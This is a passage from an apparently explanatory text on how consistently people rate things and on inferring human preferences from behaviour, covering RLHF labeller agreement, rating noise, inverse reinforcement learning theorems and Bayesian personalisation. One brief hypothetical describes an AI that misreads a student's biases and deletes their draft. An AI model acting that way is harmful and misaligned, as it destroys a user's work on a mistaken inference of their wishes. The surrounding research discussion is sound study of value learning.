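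One weakness of asking people twice is that they may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. To measure this effect, Pombo and colleagues gave each photograph a short name, such as Liv or Fred, and later asked participants to rate the photographs from the names alone. People remembered their ratings so badly that correcting for memory raised the estimated noise by only about 10 per cent. It also didn't matter whether people saw the photographs in the same order both times. Memory is a serious problem when a researcher repeats a single item, but it has little effect when the set has nine or more items.

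When people rated the same photographs twice, each extra point in the first rating went with an average of 0.9 extra points in the second, which suggests that only about a tenth of the variance was noise. For the faces in the online experiment, the correlation between rounds was 0.62, which implies that noise was nearly four tenths of the variance within a person's ratings. The photographs differed more than the faces did, with average ratings from below 2 to almost 7, so the same amount of noise was a smaller fraction of the variance. This is probably a better explanation of the gap than people rating photographs much more carefully than faces.

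How much of the stable part is shared depends on what people are judging. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared faces, natural landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks. People agreed a good deal about faces and landscapes and much less about buildings and art. They were about equally consistent with themselves in every domain, so noise does not explain the difference. The same order appeared when people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite pictures on the screen, according to *Beautiful nature* (2018), a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics. This is useful evidence because pressing keys rapidly takes more effort than moving a slider.

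Vessel and colleagues suggest that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter for everyone's daily decisions in much the same way, while the features of paintings have no shared use for most people. This fits the idea that the genome supplies crude drives and experience attaches them to everything else. It also fits the finding in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* that environment alone seemed to explain how typical a person's taste in abstract images was. An assistant planning Ana's evening could therefore rely on general taste more safely when choosing a walk by the river than when choosing an exhibition.

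### Why the range of items changes the answer

The shared part depends on which items a researcher includes, as it did with the invented ratings of disasters and evenings. If the two paintings differed three times as much in popularity, the item variance would rise from 1 to 9 and the shared part would rise from 20 per cent to 69 per cent (9 / (9 + 4)), even if Ana's and Chen's individual tastes stayed the same.

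Measured agreement depends partly on how much the items differ. Nearly everyone will agree that a supermodel is more attractive than a goblin, but people will disagree about which of two supermodels is more attractive. Albohn and colleagues found that the shared variance rose when they used a more diverse set of faces. Combining different categories of items in one set also inflates the shared part, because much of the variance then comes from differences between the categories.

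Variety does not always increase agreement. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces and found that more varied, natural photographs increased the variation between raters. One possible explanation is that large differences between the faces themselves, such as in masculinity, give people more to agree on, while differences in lighting, angle and expression give them more to interpret differently. The researchers also found that differences between raters mattered more for ambiguous traits, such as creativity, and less when the faces showed strong emotions.

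Measured agreement also depends on how people give their answers. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than rating scales. Someone who compares an agreement figure from a rating scale with one from simple choices may therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between people.

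Developers can get nearly any level of agreement about chatbot answers by choosing which answers to compare. Almost everyone will pick a fluent answer over gibberish, but the choice between a warm answer and a brisk one, when both are correct, may depend almost entirely on who is judging.

### Values within and between countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that ask people how much they care about basic values such as security, achievement, tradition and kindness to those around them. In 2011, he and Ronald Fischer used large international surveys to compare differences between countries with differences within them. For most values, people in the same country differed from one another far more than country averages did. Values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Conformity came closest to being a cultural value,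 meaning one that people within a country tend to share and that differs between countries.

For the Global Preferences Survey, published in 2018, Armin Falk and his colleagues surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries on preferences that economists study: patience, trust in others, and willingness to take risks, to give and return favours, and to punish unfairness. Differences between countries accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance in willingness to punish unfairness and about 14 per cent of the variance in patience, with the other preferences in between.

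If countries account for 10 out of 100 units of variance in a preference, two random people from the same country have an average squared difference of 2 × 90 = 180, and two people from different countries have one of 2 × 100 = 200. The square roots are about 13.4 and 14.1, so people from different countries differ by only about 5 per cent more than people from the same country do. The assistant therefore learns rather little about how patient Ana is from knowing where she comes from.

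But the remaining 90 units include noise as well as personal differences, and noise mostly averages out of a country's mean when a thousand people answer. If 40 of the 90 units are noise, countries account for 10 of the 60 stable units, or 17 per cent rather than 10. Translation can also make the countries' share look too large, because a question may mean something slightly different in another language, and the analysis then counts a difference in wording as a difference in preference.

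Small differences between countries on single questions can also add up, as small differences in many genes can. We could infer almost nothing about Ana's nationality from her answer to one question about trust, but we might infer it quite well from her answers to a hundred questions, if countries differ a little on each. So these findings are consistent with distinct national cultures, even though nationality only weakly predicts any one answer.

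The percentages also don't measure how much people agree overall, because, like heritability, they describe only differences between people. In most countries people put kindness to those close to them near the top of Schwartz's list and power over others near the bottom. In a variance component analysis with the values as items, that shared order would appear in the item term, but the split between and within countries leaves it out. A system that assumed Ana cares more about her friends than about dominating strangers would usually be right, whatever country she lived in.

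### Ratings of chatbot answers

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes an early measurement of how often people agree about a language model's answers. About 40 contractors ranked answers to the same prompts. Those whose rankings OpenAI used for training agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a separate set who had produced no training data agreed with one another on about 77 per cent.

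OpenAI also tested whether a reward model learns the preferences of particular labellers or something more general. It divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The models predicted about 70 per cent of the choices of labellers they had not trained on, compared with 72 per cent for labellers in the training data. But OpenAI had selected its labellers partly because their judgements matched those of its own researchers, and most of them were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The small gap shows that what a reward model learns carries over well within this group, but it gives little idea of how well it would carry over to the rest of the world.

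Later datasets include a much wider range of people. Hannah Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 100. The organisers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement. They also surveyed the participants, so researchers can link the scores to a person's background and stated views.

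Because the participants chose their own topics, two of them seldom judged the same answer. PRISM is useful for studying what different people want to talk about and how they score the answers they get, but we can't use it to calculate a simple agreement figure. If Brazilians score answers higher than Germans do, they may like the answers more, use the scale differently, or have asked about different things.

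Community Alignment, the dataset from which Eldagla and colleagues drew their 200 people, solves this problem because many people judged the same answers to the same prompts. It contains about 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India, and some 2,500 of its prompts were each judged by at least ten people. Researchers can therefore separate the item term from the rest. If each person judges a prompt only once, they still can't separate personal taste from noise in the choices on that prompt, but they can look for patterns in a person's choices across many prompts, for example by fitting reward models.

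Community Alignment also used sets of answers that models had generated to differ in their values. It did so because a related survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the answers on the screen express roughly the same values, people who hold different ones can't show it, and a study will find agreement that comes from its narrow range of answers.

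### From agreement to a limit on accuracy

An agreement figure puts a limit on how well a reward model can do if it has no information about who is judging. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 84 per cent of people prefer A and 16 per cent prefer B. Two random people agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.706 + 0.026 = 0.73

A model that isn't given the judge's identity has to make the same prediction for everyone. It does best by always predicting A, which is right 84 per cent of the time, and further training on such data can't raise this figure. So the InstructGPT labellers' 73 per cent agreement did not limit a reward model to predicting 73 per cent of their choices.

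In general, if two people agree with probability a, and the split is equally uneven for every pair, the limit is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

At 60 per cent agreement the limit is 72 per cent, and at 90 per cent agreement it is 95 per cent.

The limit of 84 per cent assumes that people split in the same proportion on every pair. Suppose everyone agrees on 46 per cent of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 54 per cent. Two people still agree 73 per cent of the time, since 0.46 + 0.54 / 2 = 0.73. But a model without personal information can only guess on the evenly split pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 73 per cent. Other mixtures of easy and divisive pairs give limits between these two, so an agreement rate of 73 per cent implies a limit between 73 and 84 per cent. InstructGPT's reward models, which were 72 per cent accurate on labellers from their training data, may have learned the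 shared part almost perfectly or may have fallen some 12 points short. Deciding between these possibilities requires many judgements on each pair, not just an overall rate of agreement.

The gap between the limit and 100 per cent may reflect personal preferences or noise. If 84 per cent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, a model fitted to each person would be right every time. If instead every person chooses A on 84 per cent of occasions, fitting a model to each person doesn't help, and 84 per cent remains the limit. As with the formal and casual answers, only asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases. People in the first case would repeat every choice, while people in the second would repeat only 73 per cent of them.

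The same formula, applied to how often people agree with themselves, gives the accuracy limit for a model that captures all of each person's stable preferences. If people repeat their own choices 85 per cent of the time, and everyone is equally consistent on every pair, that limit is 92 per cent. A personalised reward model could then improve on a general one by raising accuracy from 84 to as much as 92 per cent. The last 8 points would be noise, and a model that appeared to predict them would be overfitting.

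### Answers that express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings of chatbot answers have no preference behind them. If so, these ratings are not noise in the usual sense of a real preference reported imperfectly. They start from work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions later. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer because they were asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

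Ghafouri and colleagues separate these from constructed preferences, which a person forms when asked, from whatever seems important at the time. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for A that is worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues also set aside artefacts, such as answers from a rater who misunderstands the task.

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, in which one person scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In about 20 per cent of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The team examined 44 cases with differences this large in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 (57 per cent) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello", received a friendly offer of help, and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100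 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The team counted this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive.

The 57 per cent is a share of 44 cases that the researchers picked because the ratings were inconsistent, so it does not mean that most ratings in PRISM have no preference behind them. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement about which subjects a person could have a preference about. In addition, PRISM participants scored opening answers next to those of other models, so the same greeting may have deserved a high score beside three bad answers and a middling score beside three better ones. In that case the rater had a consistent preference, but the scale recorded it badly.

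Individual raters can also be inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, about 17 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for a plan to do much the same thing.

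Repeating the exact question would not reveal this. If the person gave 100 to the first wording every time and 0 to the second every time, a variance component analysis would treat the two wordings as separate items and count the difference as stable personal taste. It would do the same if one rater always took "helpful" to mean informative and another always took it to mean comforting, though the two may want the same things from a chatbot. To separate differences in values from differences in interpretation, a researcher has to vary the wording or ask people what they took the question to mean.

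In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Defenders of current practice can reply that a sufficiently rich statistical model, with a separate noise level for each rater and each item, could account for the inconsistency. Ghafouri and his co-authors accept that such models exist but point out that the inconsistency is skewed towards lower scores. The lower scores need not mean that inconsistent people are more tolerant of harm. Careless answers tend to drift towards the middle of a scale, which alone would lower the scores if most of the prompts are fairly harmful.

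Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, though the team reports that they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Background, politics and personality predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting different people. They could leave out the most inconsistent raters, but the team acknowledges that it is unclear whether this produces better reward models. If some of those raters really see less harm in the prompts, leaving them out would also remove their values from the average.

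## Why reading values from behaviour needs human assumptions

Suppose Ana answered every question attentively and gave the same answer each time it was asked. A researcher who recorded all her choices would still need an assumption about how those choices relate to what she wants. One such assumption, used in the Bradley–Terry model, is that people usually pick the option with the higher reward. Ana's behaviour alone can't confirm this, however obvious it seems.

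Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) models behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

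### One choice, three explanations

Ana always chooses a concert over a film. Each row of the table explains her choices perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for the concert | Reward for the film | What Ana does | What an assistant should book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Concert | Concert |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Concert | Film |
| Ignores reward: always picks the concert | 0 | 0 | Concert | Either |

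The anti-rational Ana dislikes concerts and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Her reward function and her planner are both reversed, and the two reversals cancel, so she acts exactly like the rational Ana. If her planner ignores reward, any reward function fits her behaviour, even one that values nothing but counting grains of sand. Mindermann and Armstrong use such a planner to prove their first theorem, which states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

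Watching Ana on a thousand more evenings, with other prices, company and weather, would not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit those evenings too. Mindermann and Armstrong even assume that the observer already knows Ana's whole policy and can predict everything she will ever do. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Changing the unit of reward, for example, doesn't change which option ranks higher. A rational person's behaviour in one setting may fit several reward functions, but an observer can usually decide between them by watching the person in enough other settings.

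Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and the concert is worth 1 to Ana and the film −1. If the assistant books the film, she loses 2 units, the maximum. But without assumptions about her planner, the assistant can't rule out the opposite rewards. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 unit on average in both cases, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the maximum. Mindermann and Armstrong apply this result to the problem here.

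Asking Ana what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is behaviour too. An anti-rational Ana who dislikes concerts would say she loves them, because saying so is how she would end up at one. Anyone would rightly dismiss this explanation as absurd, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the Ana who does the opposite of what she wants. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something.

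Applying a planner to a reward function yields a policy, so any pair that explains Ana's behaviour also describes her policy and cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. But some quite uninformative pairs come very close to that minimum. A programmer can take the description of Ana's policy and add a few lines to turn it into a planner that ignores reward. The programmer can also define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ana does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

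With that reward function, Ana never makes a mistake. If she takes the wrong tram and misses the first half of the concert, it implies that she wanted to be on that tram. Most people would say that she wanted to hear the whole concert and got on the wrong tram by accident. This explanation needs information about which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which a record of her actions doesn't contain. For example, in one well-known experiment on anchoring, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good.

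A simplicity prior commonly halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. If the sensible explanation of Ana's behaviour is 100 bits longer than an uninformative one, its starting weight is about 10⁻³⁰ times the other's. Both explanations predict all her actions equally well, so no observation can change that ratio.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, citing examples such as anchoring and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes. Simplicity might not identify the right pair even if Ana's brain contains something like wants and a planning process, and the shortest description of her behaviour includes them. The right pair would then be among the simplest, but the uninformative pairs could reuse the same short description, and the pair with both signs reversed would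 need only two extra minus signs. A few bits could favour either version, depending on the programming language. A researcher could choose a language in which the right pair is shortest, but would first have to know which pair was right.

An observer therefore needs beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

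### How people read each other

People work out what others want from their behaviour all the time, which seems to contradict the theorem. If a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, everyone nearby concludes that he is angry and wants to hurt someone. He would probably agree, and their conclusion helps them predict what he will do next.

Mindermann and Armstrong reply that the theorem applies to people as well, so people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they don't learn from observation. One version of this reply supposes that everyone has an empathy module E, a mental mechanism that takes in a person's behaviour and returns an estimate of what they want. A second mechanism uses the estimate to predict what the person will do. Since evolution gave everyone similar modules, Ben and Chen reach similar conclusions about Ana, and she reaches a similar conclusion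 about herself:

E_Ben(h) ≈ E_Chen(h) ≈ E_Ana(h*)

Here h is Ana's behaviour as others see it, and h* is the same history as she knows it, including her private thoughts.

Tooby and Cosmides's argument supports this account, since a mechanism for reading minds would be a complex adaptation. If so, the similarity of human minds helps value learning in two ways, because people want many of the same things and also interpret behaviour similarly.

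The formula describes agreement, which doesn't guarantee correctness. If everyone's module reversed every wish, Ben, Chen and Ana would still agree about Ana. Successful prediction doesn't show that an interpretation is correct either, because an explanation with both signs reversed predicts equally well. But agreement may be enough for an assistant. If it interprets Ana's behaviour as she does, she has little reason to complain that another interpretation also fits.

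The account still has limits. Empathy works best in typical situations and would become less reliable for people who had altered their own minds, or for artificial minds. The modules also differ somewhat between people and cultures. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances, so an American and an Indian might draw different conclusions about a curt waiter. Nobody knows how to write the modules as a program, either. Mindermann and Armstrong treat this as a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks people find effortless are very hard to specify for a machine.

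Developers often build their own judgements into a system without noticing. Suppose a team wants to detect clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. Click records show only that people clicked, so the programmers have to use their own empathy to choose examples of clickbait and to decide whether the finished detector works. This is harmless where most people would judge alike, but the detector may fail for readers or kinds of headline unlike those the team had in mind.

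A different objection compares values to the files on a computer. Nobody doubts that laptops have files, because files are a useful description at a level above particles. Yet a physicist could simulate every particle in a laptop without mentioning files, and an argument like the theorem would then seem to show that the laptop's physical state doesn't determine what files it holds. A rough assumption, such as that the files are whatever the file viewer displays, is good enough for most purposes. Similarly, one could assume that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would, which already excludes the anti-rational Ana.

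This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that people have no values, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because it also depends on an assumption that isn't in the data. That assumption is less precise than it seems, because someone has to say which other actions were possible. A laptop comes with a file viewer that everyone accepts, while the nearest equivalent for values is human judgement.

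A system trained to predict people won't necessarily describe them at the right level, either. With enough data, the best predictor of Ana's behaviour might be a model of her nerve cells that doesn't include "wants to stay healthy". The level of description matters when circumstances change. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep the body they were born with may act alike for decades, until a doctor offers them artificial hearts. People who are more optimistic about machine learning reply that a system could look for cases where its candidate interpretations disagree and ask the person about them. A question about artificial hearts would distinguish these two people if the system treats their answers as sincere and has both interpretations among its candidates.

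### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an AI system needs to know to do better than the person it learns from. He imagines a system that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, which he considers far from solved.

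A system that copies Ana perfectly will also take the wrong tram. To get her to the concert on time, it needs a model of her mistakes so that it can drop them and keep the rest of her behaviour. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't help here, because the most accurate model of Ana reproduces her mistakes too. Christiano therefore regards the model of error as the central part of the problem.

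Current methods mostly use very simple error models, such as one in which people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise added. Evolution shaped the many interacting processes behind their decisions, and the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their values. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. He thinks cognitive science might one day settle the question, but is more likely to show that it was not well defined.

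The preferences an observer infers from behaviour can depend heavily on which errors the observer assumes people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take (the planning fallacy) concludes that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes instead that the student cares too much about immediate rewards might conclude that the student finds late nights of writing rewarding. An AI system that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

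Simple error models work in narrow domains. Christiano thinks they are adequate for driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but not for designing a city or running a company. Arranging Ana's evening is probably more like driving. If the assistant wrongly treats her habit of choosing films when tired as a real preference, she misses a concert and can correct the assistant the next day.

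### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can write down people's biases, a system might be able to learn them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Some agents were rational, some were myopic and never noticed distant rewards, and some were overconfident and ignored the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Others valued immediate rewards too highly, so they might stop at a small reward on the way to a large one. With a noisy version of each, there were 12 types in all.

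The researchers trained a neural network to learn the planner that these agents used, then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that an optimal agent would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards instead of the real ones. The table gives averages over the 12 types of agent.

| What the method assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
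|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent is rational with random noise | 80% |
| Biases learned, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Biases and rewards learned together from an arbitrary start | 3% |

The theorem would lead one to expect the 3 per cent, because in that version the network could pair almost any reward function with a planner that fitted it. Yet this network was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of the rational agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had started from a rational planner. A developer who judged the two networks by prediction alone would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted.

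Learning the biases therefore helped, but only with an additional assumption. All the learning methods assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. Each method also needed either to start from a model of a nearly rational agent or to be given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks.

The network could also only approximate planning, which lowered its scores. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, the score for the rational agent rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. The exact calculation scored 96 per cent even for agents that gave in to temptation, better than either method that learned the biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning biases. Their figures support this for agents without noise, but the exact calculation scored only 9 per cent for two of the noisy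 types. Its average over all 12 types was 72 per cent, below both successful learning methods. Better networks could reduce the approximation error, but they would still need an assumption about rationality.

The agents were also much simpler than people, whose biases may change from one task to the next. In a later interview with Filan, Shah had become more favourable to models that treat people as rational with noise. These models give every action some probability and give better actions a higher probability, and he thought those were the properties that mattered. He also said that they fail when someone makes the same mistake every time. Random noise is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, so the model will tend to treat the result as what the person wanted.

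The shared part of human preference could supply some of the known rewards that the best method needed. Nearly everyone wants to avoid burns and to catch the train they have paid for. A system could watch how people fail at such things, learn how people in general misjudge risk and time, and allow for these errors when it infers Ana's individual preferences. Filan mentions another source of known rewards from economics, where researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. Both ideas assume that people make similar mistakes whether or not their goals are known, which is the assumption that Shah and colleagues themselves call very strong.

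### What people assume about one another

Experiments give some idea of which assumptions people use. In a 2017 paper, Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp propose that people infer others' preferences by inverting a model of how people choose. They showed participants 47 choices made by others and asked them to rank these by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model that inverted a formula much like Bradley–Terry predicted the rankings well.

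Suppose Ben wants to know whether Ana likes swimming pools. He thinks a pool is equally likely to be worth 2 units or nothing to her, and he knows that breakfast and a balcony are worth 1 unit each. Ana then chooses between two hotel rooms.

| Ana's room comes with | The room she rejects comes with | Probability that she likes pools |
|---|---|---|
| A pool | Breakfast | 73% |
| A pool | Breakfast and a balcony | 81% |
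| A pool, breakfast and a balcony | Breakfast | 57% |

Her choice is stronger evidence that she values the pool if she gave up more for it, and weaker evidence if the room had other attractions. Most people would reason this way without calculating anything. In another of the experiments, participants did not expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly. So people seem to interpret each other's choices as imperfect reflections of their preferences, which is close to the assumption developers build into reward models.

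People also need a prior about what others want, and they often base it on what they want themselves. Psychologists call this social projection. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought roughly 60 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought only about a third would. Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect and treated it as a bias.

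Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such estimates can be reasonable, because one's own answer is a sample of one person from the population. If a student initially considers every percentage equally likely, and then learns that k out of n people agreed, the best estimate of the proportion who would agree is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A student who knows only their own choice has n = 1, so the estimate is 2/3 if they agreed (k = 1) and 1/3 if they refused (k = 0). The students' own estimates were close to these, so they are not by themselves evidence of a bias.

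The formula gives everyone's answer equal weight, so it can also help detect real bias. If Ana agrees and a stranger refuses, her estimate should be 2/4, or one half. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that participants gave their own answer more weight than that of another person chosen at random, even when the researchers explained the bias or told them the true percentages. They later found that people project much more onto members of their own group than onto outsiders. This is sensible where preferences are largely shared within groups, but it leaves people with a poorer prior for strangers from other groups.

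Projecting one's own preferences onto other people works better the more widely those preferences are shared. Almost everyone wants to avoid burns, so projecting that wish almost never fails. When 84 per cent of people prefer one of two chatbot answers, someone who assumes a stranger shares their own preference will be right 73 per cent of the time, while someone who knows what the majority prefers will be right 84 per cent of the time. A pretrained model has that advantage over a single person, but its developers are still likely to project their own preferences when they decide which of a user's choices to treat as mistakes.

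## How fast evidence about one person adds up

An assistant that knows what most people prefer can be of some use to Ana immediately. When her behaviour differs from the average, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give it. If she loves the first concert it books, she may love concerts in general, or the band may have been unusually good. How much her reaction should change the assistant's estimate of her preferences depends on how much people differ and how noisy a single observation is.

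### Weighing one person's answers against the average

Let u be the difference between how much Ana likes concerts and how much people in general like them. Before the assistant has any evidence about her, its best guess for u is 0. Across people, u has variance t. Each of her concert ratings equals the general average plus u plus noise with variance s. If she rates n concerts, the noise in the mean of her ratings has variance s/n.

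When both u and the noise follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has precision 1/t and the mean of Ana's ratings has precision n/s. The weight on her own data is therefore

(n/s) / (n/s + 1/t) = n / (n + s/t)

If s/t is 4, the weight is 50 per cent after 4 observations, 75 per cent after 12 and 90 per cent after 36. Suppose people rate concerts at 10 on average, on the scale from −100 to 100, and Ana's first four ratings average 50. The assistant should estimate her liking at 30, halfway between 10 and 50.

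A ratio of 4 is reasonable for pairwise comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one choice between evenly matched options gives about as much information about the difference in reward as a direct measurement with noise variance 4. So s/t is 4 if the personal part of that difference has a standard deviation of 1. When one option is clearly better, a choice gives less information about the size of the difference.

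Using only Ana's ratings would be a mistake at first. The average squared error is t if the assistant ignores her ratings, s/n if it uses only her ratings, and s/(n + s/t) if it combines them with what it knows about other people. If s/t is 4, using only her ratings gives four times the error of ignoring them when she has made just one. After four ratings, those two methods have equal error, and combining them gives half as much.

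The assistant can't learn s and t from Ana's answers alone. It needs many people's answers to the same questions, preferably repeated, to separate noise from stable differences. Data about other people therefore affect both the starting estimate and how quickly the assistant should move away from it.

### Small differences and many topics

If people differ little on a question, t is small and the assistant learns slowly about each person. With s/t at 100, Ana's data get 11 per cent of the weight after 12 observations and 50 per cent only after 100. This usually does little harm, because the average is a good guess for nearly everyone.

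The exception is a rare but strong preference. Suppose a crowded place is worth 5 fewer units of reward to 1 person in 100, and other people don't mind crowds. The variance across people is only 0.25, but the weighting formula doesn't apply because the differences don't follow a normal distribution. If Ana turns down a crowded place in favour of an otherwise equal quiet one seven times in a row, the probability that she is one of the people who dislike crowds rises from 1 to 55 per cent. If she says that she can't bear crowds, the assistant should believe her at once.

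Learning is also slow if each topic needs its own estimate. With s/t at 4, an assistant needs 12 observations per topic to give Ana's data a weight of 75 per cent, so 50 unrelated topics need 600. Related topics need fewer. Suppose half of the variance in how much people like concerts comes from a general liking for novelty, which the assistant has already learned from Ana's choices of food and travel. This knowledge reduces its uncertainty as much as four concert ratings would, so it needs only eight ratings instead of 12 to reach the same accuracy.

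The same calculation shows how informative a person's group is. If Ana's country explains a sixth of the stable variance in some preference, knowing where she comes from is as informative as 0.8 of an observation, slightly less than one answer from Ana herself.

### Counting in bits

Information theory gives a limit that holds for any method of learning. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and *Information, Entropy, Life, and the Universe* notes that the answer carries less when they are not. Noise reduces it further. If an answer matches the person's real preference with probability p, it carries at most

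1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.75 this is 0.19.

Suppose Ana differs from the average person in ten weights, such as how much she likes novelty, quiet and company. If each weight has eight equally likely levels, identifying its level takes 3 bits, since 2³ = 8, so identifying all ten takes 30 bits. The table shows the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could supply those 30 bits.

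| Share of answers that match the real preference | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 1,033 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 159 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 57 |
| 100% | 1 | 30 |

A real system will need more answers than this, because it can't make every question ideal. But it may need fewer than 30 bits. If most people are near the middle level on each weight, or if people who like quiet usually dislike company, the system can partly guess Ana's weights before she answers anything.

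### What good questions can do

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the game of Twenty Questions to show how much good questions can reveal. Each well-designed question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 of them can pick out one thing from about a million. If a quarter of the answers were wrong at random, the same search would take at least 106 questions.

An assistant learns little from a question whose answer it can already predict. Suppose nine in ten people prefer a window seat and Ana's answers match her real preference 75 per cent of the time. Asking her about seats yields 0.07 bits of information about her preference, a little more than a third of what a question that divides people evenly would yield. Asking whether she minds being burned yields almost nothing, because nearly everyone does.

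The assistant can also make Ana's answers more reliable by offering her options that differ more. Suppose an hour of live music is equally likely to add 1 unit of reward to her evening or subtract 1. If she chooses between an evening with one hour of music and an evening with none, then under Bradley–Terry her choice will match her taste 73 per cent of the time, which gives the assistant 0.16 bits of information about her taste. If the choice is between three hours and none, and the effect on reward also triples, the figures rise to 95 per cent and 0.72 bits.

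Such extreme options show whether she likes music but not how much, since someone who likes it twice as much would also nearly always choose it. To measure how much she likes it, the assistant has to offer trade-offs, such as a concert an hour away against a film next door, and adjust the distance until she is nearly indifferent. Her answers then become noisier, because in the Bradley–Terry model people choose least consistently when they value the options almost equally.

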